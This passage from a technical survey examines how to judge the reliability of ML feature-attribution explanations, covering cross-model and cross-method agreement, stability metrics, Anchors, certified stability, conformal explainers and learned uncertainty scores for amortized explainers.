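The study covered 24 tabular datasets and five models, four based on decision trees and one logistic regression. It used only cases where all five made the same prediction, an average of 68% of the total. In 35% of model pairs, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5. To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5.

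The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so performance on new data could be worse. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic with no formal guarantees.

Another problem is that the score depends on the mix of models. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. When logistic regression is held out, the score comes from four tree-based models and averages about 0.68, but their agreement with the held-out model averages only 0.42. When a tree-based model is held out, the score averages about 0.55 and agreement with the held-out model about 0.61. Scores therefore tend to be highest when they are most misleading, and the overall figure of 89.2% does not show this. A team that considers only tree-based models will see higher scores without having better explanations.

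The score also requires several models that do the same job. This is realistic for credit scoring, where training another model takes little compute, but much less so for a large language model. Apart from a small trial on digit images, all the evidence comes from tabular data.

### Disagreement as a fact about the models

A low agreement score may reflect a real difference between models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so it doesn't depend on the applicant's other features. A tree-based model can learn that low income matters only when savings are also low, which makes the SHAP value for income depend on savings. The two models' explanations can therefore rank the features differently even when both are exact.

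Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost and logistic regression on 200 people from a census income dataset for whom both models made the same prediction. The models' top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. Explanations of XGBoost consistently emphasized marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of logistic regression emphasized education, sex and age. An auditor therefore can't use an explanation of the logistic regression model to find out whether the deployed XGBoost model relies on sex.

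Scoring explanations by their agreement with those of other models can penalize the ones an auditor most needs. Suppose a deployed model recognizes horses by a watermark on the photographs, and four comparison models trained on clean photographs do not. A faithful explanation of the deployed model highlights the watermark, so it differs from the other four models' explanations and gets a low score. Bykov and colleagues found a watermark in the 5th-percentile maps of a horse classifier, but all the networks they sampled had learned from the same watermarked photographs.

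Low agreement matters more when a reader treats the explanation as a fact about the world, such as which traits predict default. It also matters when a bank tells an applicant the reason for a denial as though it would be the same under any accurate model.

Random variation in training also causes disagreement. Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost with different seeds on the same data, and the explanations matched perfectly. This is weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because XGBoost does no random sampling by default and the new seeds probably produced the same model. Among pairs of neural networks, 34% had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10% of pairs of tree-based models.

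Hwang and colleagues vary the training seed and the SHAP seed separately to measure how much each contributes to disagreement between explanations. Retraining generally contributed more on smaller datasets, and SHAP's own randomness contributed more on larger ones. More computation can reduce the disagreement caused by SHAP's randomness, but not the disagreement caused by retraining.

### Several methods on one model

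Comparing several explanation methods on the deployed model avoids the objection that the models differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions of conflict into six measures. In an invented example, one explanation ranks five loan features as income (+), savings (+), loan size (−), age (+) and job (+). Another ranks them as income (−), loan size (−), age (+), savings (+) and job (+). The signs show the direction of influence. The table compares the two explanations, using the top three features for the first four measures.

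| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the full rankings | 0.70 |
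| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both | 0.80 |

The same two explanations can seem to agree well or not at all, depending on the measure. Chance also inflates some measures. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

One study applied six explanation methods to four datasets, using enough samples to keep computation error small. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

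In a follow-up survey, data scientists looked at conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

More recent work uses disagreement as a warning. *XALIGN* (2026) shows where TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME contradict each other, so that an analyst can investigate those regions before accepting an explanation. It treats agreement as a practical indicator of robustness, not as proof that an explanation is correct. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead withholds explanations when the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, is high.

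Few explanations might pass a rule that requires strict agreement between methods. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five explanation methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME agreed most, but on average only 31% of the words highlighted by either method were highlighted by both. In one abstract that the model classified correctly, no word appeared in all five explanations. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident.

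That last pattern suggests that agreement may partly measure how easy a case is. An exploratory fraud-detection analysis in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) supports this. The system combined XGBoost with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and gave the LSTM more weight when explanations agreed. But on the 2,880 transactions where the two models reached different decisions, higher agreement was associated with XGBoost being right. Agreement predicted whether the LSTM was right with an AUROC of 0.438, slightly worse than chance. These tests measure whether predictions are right, so they don't show how often explanations are faithful.

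### Shared assumptions and shared errors

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input to compare against. They argue that "Which method is correct?" is usually the wrong question when two methods conflict.

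Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with high income and 0 for the rest, and ignores savings. Half of all applicants have high income, and the same half have high savings. One version of SHAP fills in an absent feature independently of the known ones. For an applicant with high income, it gives income a score of 0.5 and savings a score of 0. Another version fills in the absent feature from applicants who match on the known ones, and gives each feature 0.25. The first version better shows what the model uses, and the second better shows what information predicts its output. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to this kind of dependence between features and to interactions between them, and searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree.

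Methods that make the same choices can agree on a misleading answer, as all exact Shapley methods would on Marques-Silva and Huang's classifier. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement on tabular data between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Because the two methods are so similar, their agreement adds little evidence that an explanation is reliable.

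Some arithmetic shows what agreement misses. Suppose three methods give a word scores of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, when a faithful score would be 0.10. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the scores + (mean score − faithful score)²

The total is about 0.0487, and variance accounts for 0.0003 of it, or less than 1%. The rest is error that all three share, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a similar split for language models' predictions, dividing a model's avoidable error into a part visible as disagreement within an ensemble and an invisible part that remains after pooling the predictions. Comparing repeated answers from one activation oracle, or the members of an ensemble of fast explainers, also cannot reveal the error they share.

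*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) points out that a constant background artifact can produce high agreement across models and methods, and recommends testing whether agreement exceeds chance. Such a test would correct for the 71% overlap on COMPAS, but not for an error that every method shares.

Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. After such training, an overseer would need other evidence to tell whether high agreement means that the model has become simpler to explain or only that training has raised the agreement score.

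### What agreement can support

Each comparison tests only the choices that differ between the explanations. If KernelSHAP matches TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values exactly for tree-based models, sampling error is probably small. If SHAP also matches a method based on gradients at the original input, the result is less likely to be an artifact of altered inputs. If the explanation stays the same after retraining, it probably doesn't depend on chance effects in one training run.

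Disagreement between explanations is most useful for finding out which choice of method or setting changes the result. If two versions of SHAP conflict because income and savings are correlated, an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses can choose the version that fills in features independently. If two runs of the same method conflict, the auditor needs more computation.

None of these comparisons gives the probability that an explanation is faithful. Thackshanaramana's 89.2% is the chance that another model's explanation agrees. To estimate the chance that an explanation is faithful when methods agree on it, researchers would have to measure agreement on models whose workings they know and count how often the methods agreed on a wrong explanation.

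## Stability when the input changes slightly

A local stability test needs only one model and one explanation method. An analyst alters the input slightly, recomputes the explanation and measures how much it changed. If the model treats two nearly identical inputs in the same way, their explanations should also be nearly identical.

### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

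L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of scores for input *x*, the bars denote distance, and the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a chosen radius of *x*. The result estimates the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change near a point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a radius of 0.1 and searched for the maximum using at most 200 explanations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* describes a version that takes less computation and tries 30 neighbors. A limited search can miss the maximum, so the true value may be higher than the estimate.

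Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

In many networks the gradient jumps at certain inputs, which makes the Lipschitz ratio infinite there, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are finite.

Yeh and colleagues pair this measure with infidelity, which tests how well the scores predict the effect of larger changes:

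infidelity = average of [I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

*I* is a random change subtracted from the input. I·φ(x) multiplies each feature's change by that feature's score and adds the results to give the predicted fall in the output. The rest of the bracket is the actual fall.

Suppose a loan model has two features, income and savings. For one applicant, both features equal 1, and their scores in the explanation are 0.5 and 0.2. A neighbor at a distance of 0.05 has scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the explanation changes by 0.10. Another neighbor at a distance of 0.1 has scores of 0.38 and 0.2, a change of 0.12. If no other neighbor gives a larger change or a larger ratio of change to distance, max-sensitivity is 0.12, from the second neighbor, and the Lipschitz estimate is 0.10/0.05 = 2, from the first.

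To measure infidelity, the analyst sets features to 0. Removing income lowers the output by 0.5, as the scores predict. Removing savings changes nothing, though the scores predict a fall of 0.2. Removing both lowers the output by 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.7. The squared errors are 0, 0.04 and 0.01, so infidelity, their mean, is about 0.017. An explanation that gives every feature of every applicant a score of zero has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0, but its infidelity is 0.20.

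In a study by Yeh and colleagues, 16 people used explanations to judge whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time with three others. The comparison favored the first explanation, because the researchers had defined infidelity by removing either the half of the image with the picture or the half with the caption.

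Neither stability measure has a natural threshold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare methods, so a value of 2 means little unless the analyst knows which values are typical for that method and model.

### Explanations that move while predictions stay

In an early demonstration, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a slightly altered copy of a bull mastiff photograph that looked almost the same to a person. The classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency maps for the two images were very different. On handwritten digits, adding random noise barely changed the predictions but sometimes changed the explanations greatly.

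Methods that alter inputs, such as LIME, were less stable in these tests than methods that use gradients. Some of that difference may come from LIME's sampling noise, which an analyst can measure by rerunning LIME on the unchanged input.

An attacker can also cause instability. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows an image of an abacus with added noise that people can't see. The classifier still recognizes the abacus, but the explanation has nothing to do with it.

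These demonstrations used image classifiers and small tabular models. A slight change is harder to define for text or for categories such as type of criminal charge. On the COMPAS data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compared each defendant with similar real defendants instead of generating artificial ones.

### Smoothing and its spread

Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for gradients, reduces instability in other explanations too. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have a Lipschitz constant of at most

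(largest gradient of the model) / (2 × standard deviation of the noise)

Doubling the noise halves the upper limit on how fast the explanation can change with the input, regardless of the number of features. This holds for the exact average, but averaging only a few noisy copies adds sampling error.

Smoothing can make an explanation more faithful as well as more stable, but sometimes it improves only stability. Yeh and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, smoothing cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On photographs, it cut Guided Backprop's max-sensitivity from 1.09 to 0.41 but left its infidelity at 0.15.

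The standard deviation of a feature's scores across the noisy copies also serves as an uncertainty score. It measures how much the explanation varies around this input so, unlike the standard error of the average, it does not shrink as the analyst adds copies.

Gan and colleagues point out that confidence intervals based on the average and standard deviation are valid only with a very large number of noisy copies, and that a few extreme scores can distort the average. Their method, MeTFA, uses the median instead. Suppose a pixel scores above 0.5 in nine of ten copies. If its true median were 0.5 or lower, the probability of nine or more such scores would be at most 11/1,024, or about 1%, so the pixel counts as significantly important. By the same arithmetic, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of ten scores has about a 98% probability of containing the median.

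The test treats each feature separately. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so at a 5% error rate up to 2,500 could pass by chance unless the analyst corrects for this. The result also depends on the chosen noise. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, MeTFA made explanations more stable than SmoothGrad did and only slightly affected their faithfulness on the original input.

### Uncertainty near complicated decision boundaries

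A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its output switches from one class to another. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, a gradient explanation can rank cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. Their method, GPEC, assigns higher uncertainty to explanations near such a boundary.

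GPEC needs the classifier, an explanation method and a sample of inputs. It works as follows:

1. Explain each sample input and record how noisy the explanation is, using its error bars or repeated runs. For an exact method, the noise is zero.
2. Find points on the decision boundary.
3. Measure the distance between these points along the boundary. A winding boundary makes the distances longer than a straight one does.
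4. Give each pair of inputs a similarity, which falls as the distances between the boundary points near them grow.
5. For a new input, calculate the uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at one point from values at similar points.

With a single sample input, and similarities scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the last step reduces to

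uncertainty = 1 − similarity² / (1 + noise variance)

With a similarity of 0.9 and no noise, the uncertainty is 0.19. If a winding boundary lowers the similarity to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.75. At a similarity of 0.9, a noise variance of 0.1 would raise the uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.26.

To test the method, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing regularization, which penalizes complexity and so should simplify the decision boundary and lower average uncertainty. The table shows how much average uncertainty fell from the least to the most regularized model. For the image datasets, the regularization was a penalty on the network's weights.

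| Dataset | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 26% | 0% | 2% |
| German credit | 91% | 5% | 47% |
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Clothing images | 83% | 77% | 74% |

GPEC clearly responded more than the other methods on tabular data, but not on handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small color photographs, its estimate fell only from 0.029 to 0.028. GPEC was much faster, taking 13 seconds for 100 images of digits compared with almost 12 hours for BayesSHAP, but the 13 seconds exclude the initial work of finding the boundary. GPEC currently works only for classifiers.

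The uncertainty formula does not include the explanation's scores. If the explanation method is exact, the uncertainty depends only on the inputs and the decision boundary, so a faithful explanation and a meaningless but noise-free one would receive the same value. GPEC's estimate can indicate that explanations in a region are likely to vary, but not whether a particular explanation is right. The regularization test doesn't check this either, because it compares the estimate with the model's complexity rather than with the faithfulness of explanations.

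### Anchors

Some methods attach a guarantee to a single explanation. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces scores with a rule, and when the rule holds, the model almost always gives the same output. For a restaurant review that a model classifies as negative, the rule might be "contains 'not' and 'amazing'".

A rule's precision is the probability that the model's output stays the same when the words in the rule are kept and the others change at random. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, looks for the shortest rule whose precision exceeds a threshold, which in practice is usually 0.95. A rule's coverage here is the share of inputs it applies to, not the share of cases in which a method gives an answer. A rule that lists every word of a review has a precision of 1 but applies to almost no other review.

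The algorithm estimates precision by sampling. If 960 of 1,000 altered reviews are still classified as negative, the estimate is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.948 to 0.972. This does not quite establish that the precision is above 0.95, so the algorithm may need more queries to decide between rules near the threshold. Estimating coverage can also take a lot of computation. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default version for text therefore minimizes the rule's length instead, because shorter rules tend to apply more widely.

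The method guarantees, with high probability, that the rule's precision exceeds the threshold on altered copies of this one input, but the guarantee doesn't extend to real inputs. For images, *GANchors* (2019) objects that the original method's altered images don't resemble those the model learned from. A high precision can also be uninformative. If a classifier outputs "negative" for 96% of altered reviews whichever words they keep, almost any rule will have a precision near 0.96. An analyst can check for this by measuring the precision of an empty rule.

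*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that every Anchors rule in its experiments had a precision above 0.95. Coverage was relatively high for simple tree-based models but not for LightGBM, a more complex one. High precision on a complex model may require rules that apply to few other cases. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, Anchors rules helped people predict a model's behavior on new cases more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations did.

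### Certified stability of a set of features

Another kind of guarantee concerns the features that an explanation selects, such as the top quarter of an image's patches. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a photograph that a vision transformer classifies as a goldfish. The model still predicts goldfish when given only the patches with the highest SHAP scores, but adding one more patch changes the prediction to axolotl, a kind of salamander.

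Xue and colleagues call a selection stable if no further features can change the output. With 64 patches and 16 selected, there are 2⁴⁸ possible ways to add the others, too many to check. They instead prove stability up to a radius, the number of features that anyone can add without changing the output. To do so, they replace the model with a smoothed version that keeps each feature with probability λ and averages the outputs. For this version,

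radius = (probability of top class − probability of second class) / (2λ)

The two probabilities come from the smoothed model's output on the selected features alone. If they are 0.85 and 0.10 and λ is 0.25, the radius is 1.5, so adding any one patch will not change the smoothed model's prediction. Lowering λ to 0.125 would give a radius of 3 if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually change because the model then receives only an eighth of the features at a time.

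This guarantee has no exceptions within the radius and involves no probability. However, it applies only to the smoothed model, so an overseer can't use it for a model deployed without smoothing. The smoothed model is also less accurate, especially for ResNet50, and each output takes about 64 queries. The radius can never exceed 1/(2λ), which is 2 when λ is 0.25. It is probably smaller than necessary, since in attacks on 250 images, selections often remained stable when the attack could add up to half of the image.

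Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid smoothing by estimating how often added features change the output. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to *r* features that leave the output unchanged. The analyst draws additions at random, with every possible set equally likely, and counts. To get within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the number of queries must be at least

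N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 queries, whatever the size of the model or the input. If the output never changes, a smaller sample is enough for a one-sided conclusion. After 59 additions without a change, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it.

A rate above 95% does not rule out the case in the goldfish photograph. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147. Suppose adding only one of those 147 would change the output, and the analyst tests additions of at most one patch. A sample of 59 additions would miss that patch about two-thirds of the time, though trying all 147 would find it. The distribution also favors large additions, since nearly 99% of possible sets add exactly two patches when *r* = 2.

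On 2,000 photographs, LIME and SHAP selections had higher stability rates than gradient-method selections, and all had higher rates than random selections. On tweets, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish.

Both definitions compare the model's output on the selected features alone with its output after more features are added, but neither requires the first output to match the model's answer on the full input. Suppose a model recognizes a turtle in the full image but answers "coral reef" for the selected patches, and keeps that answer when some of the other patches are added back. The selection would have a high stability rate but explain the wrong output. Xue and colleagues treat the match as a separate property, consistency, which an analyst can check with one more query. An explanation that selects every feature is both stable and consistent, so the size of the selection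 matters too.

Formal verification can prove statements about every input in a region without smoothing or sampling. *FAME* (2026) works with sets of features that provably keep the output the same while the other features vary within given limits. Attribution scores are harder to certify. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a method by Wicker and colleagues for certifying gradient explanations, but Sarpong and Commey still list certified attribution maps as an open problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends stability guarantees to circuits and warns that users could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behavior.

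### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, let the user choose an error rate. Their method uses conformal prediction, a technique that sets thresholds from past cases so that new cases meet them at a known rate. At an error rate of 5%, it takes three steps:

1. For each of several hundred or more calibration images, find the highest score threshold at which the model still gives its original answer when it sees only the pixels that reach the threshold.
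2. Choose one threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of these images.
3. In a new image, keep every pixel whose score reaches the chosen threshold.

The method doesn't need correct explanations for calibration, since it compares the model only with itself. Explaining all the calibration images takes the most computation. After that, each new image needs only its own explanation and a comparison with the threshold.

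If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its own threshold will be at least as high as the chosen one about 95% of the time. In those cases, the kept region contains a set of pixels sufficient to reproduce the model's answer. The 95% is an average over images, so the method could fail much more often on an unusual kind of image.

The kept region itself isn't guaranteed to reproduce the answer, though Alkhatib and Lowry present it as sufficient. It may also contain other pixels, which can change the answer, as in the goldfish example. Their own results suggest that this happens. On five of their datasets, they tried 100 combinations of dataset, explanation method and way of setting the threshold, aiming for 95% in each. In 71 of them, the kept region reproduced the model's answer less than 95% of the time, and the lowest figure was 73%. Some of the shortfalls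 are small enough to be chance. Keeping whole groups of neighboring pixels helped, and all results for those versions were at least 90%.

A poor explanation can meet the target by keeping almost the whole image. Regions from KernelSHAP covered at least 93% of the image on average on every dataset. Regions from FastSHAP, which trains a network to approximate Shapley values in a single pass, covered 24% on a dataset of animal photographs but 95% on a dataset of flowers. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% raised the animal figure to 49%. A very large region means that the scores did little to separate the pixels the model needs from the rest.

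### Stability as evidence

An explanation that is the same for every input passes every test of whether scores change, and less obviously flawed explanations can pass too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a stability score based on how cleanly the features' attribution distributions separate, but acknowledges that completely unfaithful explanations can reach the maximum. A faithful explanation can also get a low stability score when the features' true importances are nearly equal.

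Combining stability with a measure of fidelity only partly solves this. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives each input a trust score, which is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, an explanation with a perfect stability of 1 and a fidelity of 0.2 gets 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 on both. The framework also adds a tiny constant to every score in an explanation, because some overfitted models produce explanations in which all scores are zero. If the scores for the noisy copies of the input are also all zero, the explanations match and stability is 1.

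A faithful explanation should change where the model's behavior changes. Suppose a loan model relies only on income for applicants under 30 and only on savings for everyone else. If two applicants are nearly identical but one is 29 and the other is 30, a faithful explanation highlights income for the first and savings for the second, and a stability test penalizes it for that difference. Smoothing the explanation across the two ages would make it more stable, but it would be wrong for both applicants because it would give income and savings similar scores.

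Whether such a change is a defect depends partly on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones such as background noise. Someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon should look for influences that persist across similar inputs. An overseer who asks why a model gave a particular output is closer to the first case.

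Testing a model's predictions is no substitute for testing its explanation. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models that differ only in the weight on one feature, and that feature is zero in all the test data. The models therefore have the same accuracy and calibration on that data, but their gradients differ. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker could work this way. The paper proposes comparing a model's sensitivities with a reference profile, which can detect a departure from the reference but cannot establish that the reference model was sound.

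An unstable explanation is stronger evidence of error when the model is stable. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation changes much more than the model does around an input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. An analyst can therefore compare the two changes over the same neighbors. In the loan example, the model switches from income to savings at age 30, so the jump in the scores is correct. If the model used income and savings the same way on both sides of 30, the same jump would mean that at least one of the two explanations was wrong.

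## Predicting which explanations are poor

Error bars and stability tests need many extra model queries for each explanation. A learned quality predictor does most of its computation in advance. It learns from an explanation method's past errors, then estimates the error of each new explanation. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for explainers that are themselves learned.

### Explainers that imitate an expensive method

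An amortized explainer is a model trained to reproduce, in a single pass, the scores of a method that takes more computation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how to train one for a text classifier in two stages. The first stage computes sampled Shapley values for a set of training texts. The second trains a language model with one added linear layer to predict each word's score from the text alone. The trained model can then score a new text without running the classifier on altered copies of it.

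The savings in computing time can be large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed 20 hours on one graphics processor to compute reference explanations for 4,000 Yelp reviews, or 18 seconds per review. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), production risk systems need explanations within milliseconds. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) cautions that few people outside industry need that many explanations of a model that stays the same.

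Training can use noisy sampled scores because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but the trained explainer can still be badly wrong on a particular input. On the Yelp reviews, the average rank correlation between the fast and reference explanations was only about 0.2. For the worst 5% it was negative, which is worse than a random ranking.

Newer learned explainers also vary in accuracy across datasets. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) trains a model that outputs Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. Their average rank correlation with reference values was 0.97 on one dataset and 0.65 on another.

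### Two uncertainty scores

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their method selective explanations. It first computes an uncertainty score for each fast explanation in one of two ways.

Deep uncertainty measures disagreement between explainers. They train the same explainer *k* times with different random seeds and compute

deep uncertainty = (1/dk) × Σ (variance of feature *i*'s score across the *k* explainers)

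The sum runs over all *d* features. Dividing by *k* doesn't affect which inputs look most doubtful, because *k* is the same for every input. The experiments used 20 explainers.

Learned uncertainty needs only one extra network, *s*, which predicts the error directly. Training chooses the network that minimizes

Σ [s(x) − ℓ(fast explanation of x, sampled explanation of x)]²

Here ℓ is the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores, and the sum runs over the training inputs. The sampled explanations use 12 orderings of the features.

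Deep uncertainty misses any error that all 20 explainers share. Learned uncertainty can detect such errors because it compares the explainer with something else, but the sampled explanations have errors of their own. If those errors are unrelated to the explainer's, the network learns to predict

true squared error of the fast explanation + variance of the sampled scores

Adding sampling variance to the true error can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose one fast explanation has a true error of 0.02 and a sampling variance of 0.05, while another has a true error of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01. The network would ideally predict 0.07 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the better explanation would look worse.

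### The threshold and the fallback

For a chosen coverage α, here the share of inputs that keep their fast explanation, the threshold is the lowest value *t* for which

share of calibration inputs with uncertainty ≤ t is at least α

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a coverage of 80%, *t* is the 800th-lowest uncertainty score. An input above the threshold gets a mixture:

mixed explanation = λ × fast explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

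To choose λ, Monteiro Paes and colleagues sort the calibration inputs into bins by uncertainty. In each bin they compare the two explanations with a second, independently sampled one:

λ = Σ (sampled − second sampled)·(sampled − fast) / Σ ‖fast − sampled‖²

The dot means multiplying the differences feature by feature and adding the results. If the errors are independent and the sampled scores are right on average, λ is close to V/(E + V), where E and V are the average squared errors of the fast and sampled explanations, respectively. The mixture's error is then EV/(E + V), which is lower than both E and V. With E = 0.3 and V = 0.1, λ is 0.25 and the error is 0.075.

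If a sampled explanation takes *n* queries, the average per input at coverage α is 1 + (1 − α)*n*. Twelve orderings of a 100-word review take 1,201 queries, so 80% coverage reduces the average to about 241.

### How well the scores find errors

The experiments covered two tabular tasks, predicting a person's income and predicting how widely people will share a news article. They also covered two language models, one that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative and one that detects toxic text. The experiments measured an explanation's true error as its mean squared difference from a reference explanation that used far more queries.

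The table shows how well each uncertainty score ranked explanations by true error (1 is perfect). It also shows how much the average error fell when Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept only the half of the explanations with the lowest uncertainty. The figures for the kept half are upper limits, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Task | Rank correlation, deep | Rank correlation, learned | Error, all | Error, kept half | Error, withheld half |
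|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

For toxic text, the withheld half of the explanations had about eight times the error of the kept half, but for news articles it had only about one and a half times the error. Withholding half of the news explanations would therefore help a reader little.

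The study also compared the scores with an oracle that ranks explanations by their true error and keeps those with the lowest. On both language models, learned uncertainty did almost as well as the oracle. For Yelp reviews, even selecting by true error would therefore not bring the error of the kept half much below 0.07.

For toxic text, a network trained on sampled explanations ranked the fast explainer's errors very well, even though the sampled explanations had larger errors themselves. This is possibly because both kinds of explanation have large errors on inputs with large Shapley values. The network could then succeed by recognizing those inputs, without detecting whether an explanation puts the words in the right order. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some explanations have a large squared error but still rank the features well.

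Recomputing the doubtful explanations improved the worst ones. When 20% of Yelp reviews received the mixture, the average error of the worst 5% of explanations fell by about 30%, and by more on the tabular tasks. When half of the reviews received it, the rank correlation for the worst 5% went from negative to positive.

More computation did not always help. For news articles and toxic text, replacing doubtful explanations with sampled ones raised the average error, while mixing the two lowered it.

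One test measured how much the model's accuracy fell when the highest-scoring words were deleted, instead of using the reference scores. The recomputed explanations identified words that mattered more to the model, which is evidence that they were more faithful on average. The test did not check whether a low uncertainty score marks a faithful explanation. Both language models were classifiers, and the study did not cover models that generate text because no amortized explainers existed for them.

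### Intervals from CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, also train an explainer, but its targets come from changes in the model's loss (its error against the true label) rather than from Shapley values. They remove one feature at a time and record how much the loss rises. Each feature's target is its share of the total increase. If the loss is 0.2 with both income and savings, 0.8 without income and 0.4 without savings, the increases are 0.6 and 0.2, so the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. Computing the targets for *N* inputs with *p* features takes *N*(*p* + 1) model queries.

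The intervals come from bootstrapping the training set *M* times and training an explainer on each version. Each feature's final score is the median of its *M* scores, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. These intervals show which features have uncertain scores, whereas deep uncertainty gives one number for a whole explanation.

Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 3s. For 100 new images, they compared each pixel's rank in the explanation with its rank by actual effect on the output. Among the most important 2.5% of pixels, those with wider intervals tended to have larger rank errors. This correlation was significantly better than chance with five explainers and stronger with 100.

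They describe a high correlation as a sign of good calibration, but it is closer to a measure of discrimination. A test of calibration would count how often the 90% intervals contain the correct score. Also, with five explainers, each interval is close to the range from the lowest score to the highest.

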